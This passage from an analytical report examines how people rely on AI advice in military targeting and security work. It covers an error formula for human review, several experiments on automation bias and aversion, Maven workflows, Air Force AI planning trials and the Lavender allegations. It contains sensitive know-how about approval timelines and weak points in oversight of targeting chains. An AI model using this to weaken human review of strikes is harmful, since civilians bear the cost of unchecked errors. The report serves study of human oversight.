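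The fullest display still improved overall results. People responded correctly, by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 61.8% of cases with bare advice and 66.9% with the full display. Accepting all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%. The gain came from people agreeing more often with a system that was usually right, so it depends on the system's accuracy. If people responded the same way to a weaker model, the full display would make results worse once the model was right less than about 47% of the time. At 30%, the level to which Maven's detectors fell in unfamiliar terrain, people would respond correctly in 51% of cases with bare advice and 48% with the full display. They might trust such a poor system less, but only after finding out that it was poor.

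*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and lists highlighted features, similar cases and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance. Second opinions and designs that make people think harder did better. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so a trained imagery analyst might get more from highlighted features. Most of the experiments also asked people to make a decision before they saw the AI's advice. Working displays often show the AI's detection box on the image from the start, so the operator has no independent first judgment to compare it with.

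Some explanations help. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and another that links better reliance to people's ability to check a claim themselves. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier findings that people are more likely to question the AI when a picture and a text explanation conflict, but that a wrong picture and a wrong text together doubly mislead them. In the launcher case, a link to ten seconds of video from another angle would probably help more than a paragraph of reasons, because the operator could see the pipe.

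### Defaults, order and the accept button

A default is what happens if the operator changes nothing. If a SOC's case form opens with "benign" already filled in, a hurried analyst who presses save closes the case, whereas a form that opens with "needs review" would send it to a colleague. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system also leans toward review. Every form has some default, even if it is only an empty field. The safest choice depends on which mistake would do more harm, and for a strike, the default should be that no strike takes place.

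The order of options matters because people rarely examine all of them equally. Van Gerwen and colleagues list primacy bias, the tendency to remember the first item in a series best, among the biases studied in people who attribute cyberattacks. This bias concerns memory, so it doesn't prove that operators choose the first option more often, but an operator who runs out of time will at least have looked at the top of the list. CETaS also warns of anchoring, where an early AI report of an imminent attack may keep shaping officials' view of the threat after human analysts have lowered the estimate. The sorting rule therefore deserves as much attention as the items. In the Maven Smart System, a commander can sort weapons by time to strike, which puts the fastest option first. Sorting by expected harm to civilians would put a different option first.

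A one-click accept button makes it easy to agree. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and rely on AI less blindly when a right answer is clearly worth the effort. An operator's decisions often matter a great deal, but a badly designed form can make disagreeing much more work. Suppose an operator has an hour for 40 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. Accepting takes five seconds, while rejecting takes three minutes because the form demands a reason code and a written justification. An operator who rejects all ten wrong ones has about 41 seconds left to examine each recommendation, while one who accepts everything has 85. If both buttons required the same one-line reason, the operator would no longer lose time by disagreeing.

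## When people accept or reject AI advice: the experiments

A form that makes AI advice slow to reject does harm only when the advice is wrong. Reviewers also reject correct advice, and each time they add an error that the AI had not made. Whether human review reduces or increases mistakes depends on how often reviewers reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### When a human check reduces errors

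Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The AI gives the right answer in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer then keeps or reverses each answer. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that the reviewer reverses, and *r* the share of right answers that the reviewer reverses. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right. The errors left at the end are the mistakes the reviewer let through plus the right answers the reviewer spoiled:

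final error = (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *ar*

If the AI is right 90% of the time, 100 answers include 10 errors. A reviewer who corrects half of them leaves five. If the same reviewer also reverses one in ten of the 90 right answers, that adds nine errors. The final error rate is 14%, compared with 10% without review.

The check helps when the final error is below the AI's own error rate, 1 − *a*. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

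(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*, which is the same as *a* < *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*)

A reviewer improves accuracy only if correct reversals outnumber wrong ones. The reviewer in the example improves any AI that is right less than 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%, of the time, and harms a better one. To improve an AI that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its mistakes must wrongly reverse fewer than one in 18 of its right answers. At 99% accuracy, the limit is about one in 200. A reviewer who helped when the detectors were poor can therefore lower accuracy once the detectors improve, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. When Tsegai and colleagues' triage agents checked their own work, their correct reversals did not outnumber their wrong ones.

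The formula gives every error the same weight, but a commander rarely would. If all 100 answers recommend a strike, the reviewer stops five wrongful strikes and cancels nine justified ones, so the review is worth having if a wrongful strike does more than 1.8 times the harm of a missed target. If all 100 recommend holding fire, the same reviewer, reversing at the same rates, finds five real targets and orders nine wrongful strikes. Letting a person overrule the software is therefore much easier to defend when they can do so only to stop an attack.

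### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often future officers follow wrong advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

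Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. Then they judged ten more in seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most first answers, participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

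The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. Members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0%.

Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was right. The paper describes the totals as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, about 44% of them with AI advice, right or wrong, which makes roughly 519 trials, very close to the reported 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. A separate analysis in the paper avoids the problem by using only the 870 trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes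 to AI. The adjusted rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Halving the totals in the simpler analysis gives nearly the same rates, as expected if half the advice was right.

The paper's figure for algorithm aversion has a larger problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But they count a trial as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. This apparently includes trials in which the participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was no reason to switch.

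The 44% of trials classed as "averse" is not a usable rate of under-reliance, because it may include many trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right. As a rough estimate, 258 of the 516 trials had right advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, 199 of those 258 needed no change, and the AI offered a needed correction in the other 59. Only about 30 of the 229 "averse" trials would then be real refusals. The true refusal rate might be near half, but it could be quite different, since the paper's tables do not give the accuracy of first answers.

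Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it did not, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Whether the adviser was labelled AI or human made almost no difference to the cadets (6.5% and 6.1%). Elsewhere the paper gives higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

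Considering test results is good practice if the adviser was tested as described. In this experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the untested one, but the cadets had no way of knowing that. An operator similarly has no way of knowing whether the tests behind a vendor's claim were run on terrain like that on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Several other differences could also explain the results. The surveys were three years apart, during which chatbots became part of ordinary student life. The cadets were mostly men from one American institution, while the comparison group was mostly women and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited by the course director completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course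 credit.

Skill at the task may matter most. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer, so switching is not much of a failing. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill.

The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants answered only once in rounds without advice, so the researchers could not tell whether people overlook things when a system gives none.

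### Knowledge, skill and willingness to switch

In a larger survey of the public, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI from their answers to two quiz questions, their experience with programming and AI products, and their exposure to AI.

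People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret the results as showing that novices avoid AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed are more balanced.

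The curve shows who changes their mind, not who makes mistakes. Advice in the survey was as likely to be right as wrong, so many switches were improvements. Among people who had done worst in practice, those with more AI background were more accurate, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. For them, being more willing to accept a correction was helpful. Measuring over-reliance therefore requires separating the switches that improved an answer from those that made it worse.

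Practice scores had a clearer effect. Participants who got none of the five practice pictures right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The high scorers switched in about 20% of rounds when the AI had been through testing and 16% when it had not. A thoroughly tested human analyst persuaded people about 24% of the time regardless of practice score, so participants who had just learned they were good at the task resisted the AI more than they resisted a trained colleague.

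Even within this survey, the effect of the AI label depended on how thoroughly the advisers were said to have been tested. People followed the human more often when the survey described both advisers as thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced person.

Working professionals may resist AI advice for reasons that a short survey cannot capture. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI agent recommended user-interface settings. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the agent's recommendations were easier to explain, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts accepted recommendations more readily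 when the presentation changed each time, and their survey answers suggested they did so deliberately. Choosing interface settings is very different from judging an attack, but some skilled people are reluctant to engage with AI in both tasks.

### Random advice about whether to strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference to AI advice. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

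Before the task, the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, introduced itself as a fallible partner. After the participant gave a first answer, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8%. People also reversed their decision on whether to fire in 61.9% of cases. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49 and were no more confident afterwards, at 48. The robot's physical presence made no difference to the reversals. In a second experiment, with on-screen robots, people again changed their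 answers in most cases, slightly more often when the most human-looking robot disagreed.

If first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall, people reversed roughly 72% of their wrong first answers and 53% of their right ones when the robot disagreed. They evidently had some sense of when their memory had failed them, but they still abandoned more than half of their correct answers in those rounds.

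The task was mainly a test of memory, and Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not design it to reproduce how the military identifies targets. An unsure person can reasonably assume that a machine built for a job is usually right at it. In this experiment the researchers had made the robot's advice worthless, but participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so nothing showed them this.

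The error formula shows how much that arrangement matters. Across all rounds, the participants' final answers differed from the robot's in about 34% of the cases where it was wrong and 8% of the cases where it was right. (These rates, like the previous pair, are approximations derived from the published figures.) With a robot that was right half the time, people were about 63% accurate, worse than if they had ignored it. If they had reacted the same way to a robot that was right 90% of the time, they would have been about 86% accurate, far better than they were alone but slightly worse than the robot. Deferring this much improves people's accuracy only once the robot is right about two-thirds of the time.

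People still seem to be swayed by an adviser's recommendations after months of working together. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human mission assistant. The cadets then faced a fictional wartime dilemma in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

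About half of the cadets who had changed their answer later returned to their original one. The dilemma had no correct solution, so the result shows that the cadets were influenced but not whether they were led into error. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some people change an answer just because they are asked again. Still, the figures for robot and human advisers were nearly identical, which makes it less likely that soldiers would discount a familiar assistant just for being a machine. But the human-adviser group had only 21 cadets, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

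### Experiments in which the AI label lowers acceptance

People can also die when operators reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the largest experimental study of military personnel, and it found reluctance of this kind. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions with a replica of a real targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when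 it came from a decision-support system, especially when the expected harm to civilians and their property was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract, in which the researchers contrast their result with "widespread fears of automation bias". Shereshevsky is more cautious, calling it a single study with clear limitations. But unlike the other experiments, the study has the advantages of a realistic interface and participants from an armed force that uses such systems in war.

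If people approve fewer strikes when the advice is labelled as coming from software rather than an officer, that is good evidence of aversion, but they may still rely on the software too much. Suppose half of the proposed strikes deserved approval, and people approved 80% of those backed by an officer and 70% of those backed by software. They would be warier of the software but would still approve too many of the strikes it backed. If more detail raised approval of those strikes to 80%, the aversion would be gone, but more people would die by mistake.

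Cybersecurity experiments have found a similar reluctance. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, asked 57 master's students to assess eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. The researchers attributed the final recommendation in each report to either a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students disagreed with a recommendation more often when they believed it came from the AI. Knowledge of machine learning made no difference, but students with more security expertise tended to agree more with the recommendations.

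The students' ratings of bias were statistically equivalent for the AI and the human expert, and rose only when the students disagreed with a recommendation, whichever source it was attributed to. So their extra disagreement with the AI must have another cause, perhaps doubt about its competence. Van Gerwen and colleagues think the results may be relevant to first-tier SOC analysts but want experiments with experienced professionals before anyone generalises. A first-tier analyst also works through hundreds of cases in a week, whereas the students had eight reports and were presumably curious about them.

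A pilot study described in Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* used everyday dilemmas, such as a suspicious email or a request to approve a software update. People trusted identical advice less when they thought it came from an AI. The university has not given the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the pilot agrees with the preceding evidence but adds little to it.

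Senior American officers express conditional trust in AI when researchers ask them directly. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine hypothetical AI-enabled military technologies. Many features of the technologies varied at random and at the same time, which let Lushenko estimate the effect of each one. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's Modern War Institute article about the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses.

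On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and software shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 for systems that would kill the most civilians. International regulation raised trust, but it made no difference whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems without an accountable human. The published scores of military detectors are far below that level.

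Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer uncritically to machines. The survey supports this as a description of their attitudes, but it cannot show what the same officers would do if a red icon appeared on their screen and they had ninety seconds to decide. This is partly because each scenario supplied facts that an operator rarely has, such as how precise the system is and how many civilians it will kill. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and that measures of trust do not show whether people follow the right advice.

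Nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities took a version of the survey in November 2023. They trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets were more cautious, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. But the two groups may not differ much, because the trainees were weighing inaccuracy against success in an imaginary war, while the cadets were giving a general opinion.

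### Why the results point both ways

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments arises because researchers compared different things. Someone can trust software less than a human colleague and still follow its wrong advice too often, and most of these experiments could detect only one of these tendencies.

| Experiment | Comparison | Evidence of over-reliance? | Evidence of aversion? |
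|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and public, after wrong AI advice | Yes | Unclear, because agreement seems to count as refusal |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Switching after human or AI advice | Only if good switches are separated from bad | Yes, relative to a tested human |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Answers before and after random advice | Yes | Little, and no human adviser for comparison |
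| *Black Box Warfare* | Strike approvals by source | Only where the right decision is known | Yes |
| van Gerwen and colleagues | Disagreement by source | No | Yes |
| Lushenko | Stated trust by feature | No | Attitudes only |

Confidence probably explains another part of the difference. Holbrook and colleagues designed a task that left people unsure of what they had seen, and people reversed their answers in most cases when the AI disagreed. The West Point cadets could check the visible features of the aircraft against a guide, had scored well in practice, and followed wrong advice about one time in 12. In both experiments people had to go against their own first answer to follow the AI, so what differed was probably how firmly they held that answer. An operator's confidence will change during a shift. An imagery analyst may be certain about a tank in open desert but have almost no idea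 about a blurred shape under trees, where the detector is also least reliable.

The consequences of agreeing also matter. In the Israeli experiments, aversion was strongest when a strike would do the most damage. In the simulated drone mission, people who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies. Both patterns could mainly reflect reluctance to kill, with the source of the advice mattering less. To distinguish this reluctance from distrust of the software, an experiment would need software that sometimes advises against a strike the participant favours. People who distrust the software would reject that advice too, whereas people who are reluctant to kill would welcome it.

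The advice in the aircraft surveys and the robot experiments was right only about half the time. No armed force would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate, and people behave differently with a reliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After 200 correct alerts, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. The 8% and 18% from the aircraft task therefore cannot be used as 1 − *c* when applying the formula to a working detector, and may well be too low.

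The final difference is what happens if the person does nothing. A cadet who ignored the advice kept their own answer, so inertia protected against automation bias. On most working displays, the detection is already on the map, and an operator who does nothing leaves it there for the next person. Inaction that would count as rejecting advice in a survey therefore becomes acceptance in an operations room. This is another reason why laboratory rates probably underestimate over-reliance in operations and overestimate aversion.

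### Whether a person and an AI do better together

An experiment that shows people improve with AI help may not show whether the AI would have done better alone. Lushenko cites a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The error formula helps explain this result. When two advisers disagree about a yes-or-no question and nobody knows anything else about the case, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate one. Departing from that policy lowers accuracy on average, so a person who trusts the AI only some of the time will usually be more accurate than the worse of the two and less accurate than the better. The participants in the drone simulation would have been in this position if the robot had been 90% accurate.

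A person and an AI together can do better than either alone only if the person knows something about which cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose a detector judges 100 images, 80 of clear ground and 20 of snow. It is right about all the clear ones and half of the snowy ones, for 90% overall. An analyst who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of image would double the errors, from 10 to 20, by judging every image. If the analyst knows to leave the clear images to the detector and judge only the snowy ones, the errors fall to four, even though neither has become more accurate.

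That knowledge is specific to particular conditions and goes out of date. Maven's models failed in snow in 2022 and began to improve after vendors retrained them, so an analyst who kept overruling every detection in snow would eventually have made things worse. Keeping up requires recent results, broken down by the conditions that affect the model's performance. An analyst who works with the imagery every day can gather some of these informally. A commander who receives a single red icon, with no indication that there was snow on the ground, cannot tell whether to trust the detector or send the image back.

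## How AI recommendations reach commanders and are approved

By the time a commander sees a target marked as hostile, analysts, staff officers and software have each partly determined whether to strike it. The commander's approval therefore depends heavily on which checks other people made or skipped earlier.

### From detection to strike on one screen

Before the Maven Smart System, an analyst might have had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. CSIS reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven combines the separate feeds on one map and adds the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.

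In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a single user selects an object that the software has detected and boxed on screen, compares the weapons that the software has ranked, orders the strike and watches the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a longer process, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Intelligence analysts review the images that the software highlights. Soldiers then narrow the candidates to valid, lawful targets, rank them by priority and assign them to firing units. The strike request goes up the chain of command, and analysts assess the damage after the strike.

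The people in this chain check different things. An analyst judges whether the object the AI has boxed in the image is a launcher, and whoever checks that the strike is lawful needs to know who else is nearby. The commander decides whether the strike is worth carrying out, presumably relying on the first two judgements. CSIS describes human validation of the AI's labels but no separate check on its ranking of weapons. If the software has an outdated fuel figure for one aircraft, the user sees a wrong ranking and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

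Large language models let users ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary language and get proposed courses of action in reply. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. An unnamed official at NGA, the satellite-imagery agency, credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

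This layer can make a simple mistake persuasive. Suppose a vision model mistakes the same water tanker for a launcher on six mornings. An analyst who opens the images may notice the error, but a language model that reads only the list of detections may report that a launcher leaves the compound at dawn every day. That report would sound like knowledge of the enemy's habits, and checking any one image would not be enough to disprove it.

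Anthropic's Claude still powered these tools when CSIS described them in 2026. By then, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and President Trump had given federal agencies six months to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label requires military vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court, with mixed early results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks.

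### How widely armed forces use Maven

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, according to Manson's book. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands now use the system. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

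NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and that NATO keeps the data on its own servers. Member states can restrict how the alliance uses the intelligence they supply. An article from AFCEA, a defence-technology association, describes how software can enforce such restrictions, such as a country's "not for targeting" tag on an image, instead of relying on staff to remember them.

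The best-known measure of Maven's productivity comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and Probasco does not say how performance was measured. The headcount also leaves out the work of at least 21 software and AI companies that helped build the system.

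### Does speed cost judgement?

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that the interface lets users direct the system and validate the AI's labels. That shows people can check the labels, but not how often they do or how many errors they catch. CSIS gives no error rates from before or after Maven's introduction.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, offers a better argument for the claim. He said in 2026 that before these tools, people spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff would have up to 33 times as many hours for analysis. They could handle ten times as many targets and still spend more than three times as long analysing each one.

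But an armed force can also use the time saved to cut staff. If Cukor's 3% applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. A cell of 20 could then supply at most a third of that, even if its members spent all their time on analysis. Cukor was speaking offhand about a whole era of military work, so this is only a rough illustration. It does show that faster software can lead to more or less careful decisions, depending on how commanders use the time it saves.

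Some of the speed helps commanders' judgement. Stanley said in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with detections already marked. A commander whose image is ten minutes old is less likely than one whose image is five hours old to hit a building that a family has entered since the image was taken. The risk is that the commander also feels obliged to decide in minutes.

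### How long an approver has

If one commander had approved 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without a break, the average time for each would have been

24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 1.44 minutes

or about 86 seconds. Twenty commanders working 12-hour shifts would have had 14.4 minutes for each strike. The public accounts do not give the number of approvers, so nobody outside the military can tell which figure is closer.

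Neither figure measures how much review a target received. Armed forces prepare many targets long before a war, particularly fixed sites such as airfields, radar stations and headquarters. Staff may have spent days on each one, and a commander can approve a whole list at a single meeting. If 800 of the 1,000 targets were on such a list and each needed a 30-second final check, those checks would take 400 minutes. A lone approver would then have 1,040 minutes for the other 200 targets, or just over five minutes each.

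The average therefore obscures two separate risks. For a launcher that appears during the day, five minutes may not be enough. A building on the list may have been reviewed thoroughly, but years ago, and a 30-second check will not reveal that it has since changed hands. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war to outdated intelligence, among other failings.

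According to Probasco, Army leaders have set a much faster goal for firing units of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision, which is enough time to dismiss an obvious tractor but not to check who lives in a house. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

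### AI-written battle plans in US Air Force experiments

Commanders decide both which target to attack and how to attack it. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested whether AI can draft plans of attack, called courses of action, in a series of two-week experiments named DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

In the second experiment, held in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team built tools for choosing the best weapon against an identified target. The developers first watched crews work without AI. At the end, teams with AI tools competed against teams without them, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The algorithms generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)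 calculates this as a 400-fold difference in rate.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, since human plans contain mistakes too. But the department also reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as people did, so if the error rates are the same, it also produced about 30 times as many flawed options.

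Someone has to check the plans for those flaws, which takes time. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need 100 hours to read one vendor's output. In practice the user will look at only the first few, so the value of generating hundreds depends on whether the software ranks the best ones first. The eight seconds also exclude checking time. If a planner needs three minutes to test a plan for subtle errors, checking all ten takes half an hour, longer than the human team took to write three. Checking only the top three takes nine minutes, which is still faster than writing plans from scratch.

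The third experiment, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or tracing a strange electronic signal. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. The human teams took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster. A participating officer described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

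The gap in quality is large, but the conditions favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, says the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of new information, which the human operators often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The article also reports that the company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its tool could read it. Operators used to classified networks had to work with unclassified approximations, and people simulated the weather by hand.

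The 97% is the best score among several tools, whereas the 48% is for the human plans in general. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out. Still, staff in war often face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to where AI planners would help most.

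In May 2026 the Air Force linked several AI tools. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one that recommended what to do about a target, another that ranked the means of doing it, and a third that added support such as refuelling. One captain's team had needed up to an hour for a single task, and with the tools it completed five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way.

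Errors can compound when AI tools are linked in sequence. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and no later tool corrects an earlier mistake, the final plan is sound about 73% of the time. Ohlund wants staff to offer a general "the highest quality menu of decisions". A general who chooses from that menu may never learn that the first tool misjudged the target, because every option depends on that tool's output.

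The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026 and has published no performance figures from it. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed in the scenarios while the crews were working. The published results of the series measure how quickly and how well people and software produce plans, but not how often a commander who receives a flawed AI plan notices the flaw.

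### The dispute over Israel's Lavender system

The most serious allegations about rushed approval concern the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

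According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after a manual check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Such a check would catch women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would not distinguish a fighter from a male relative, neighbour or policeman with similar habits. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

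The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Later reporting cast doubt on parts of the denial. The same month, the Guardian described a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained a machine-learning tool that used known members of a group to find others. The officer also stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that officers had previously needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops had attacked without any such confirmation.

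An officer can spend 20 seconds on a check even when the army's written rules require independent examination. The army has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one, so we cannot tell from the accounts how common the short checks were. But the officers' descriptions are consistent with each other, and a denial based on what the rules require does not address the complaint that people did not follow them.

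Lavender's output would also be harder to check than a box on a drone image. An analyst can look at the image to judge whether the shape in the box is a launcher, but a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Checking a score of 87 means going back through the calls, contacts and movements behind it, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

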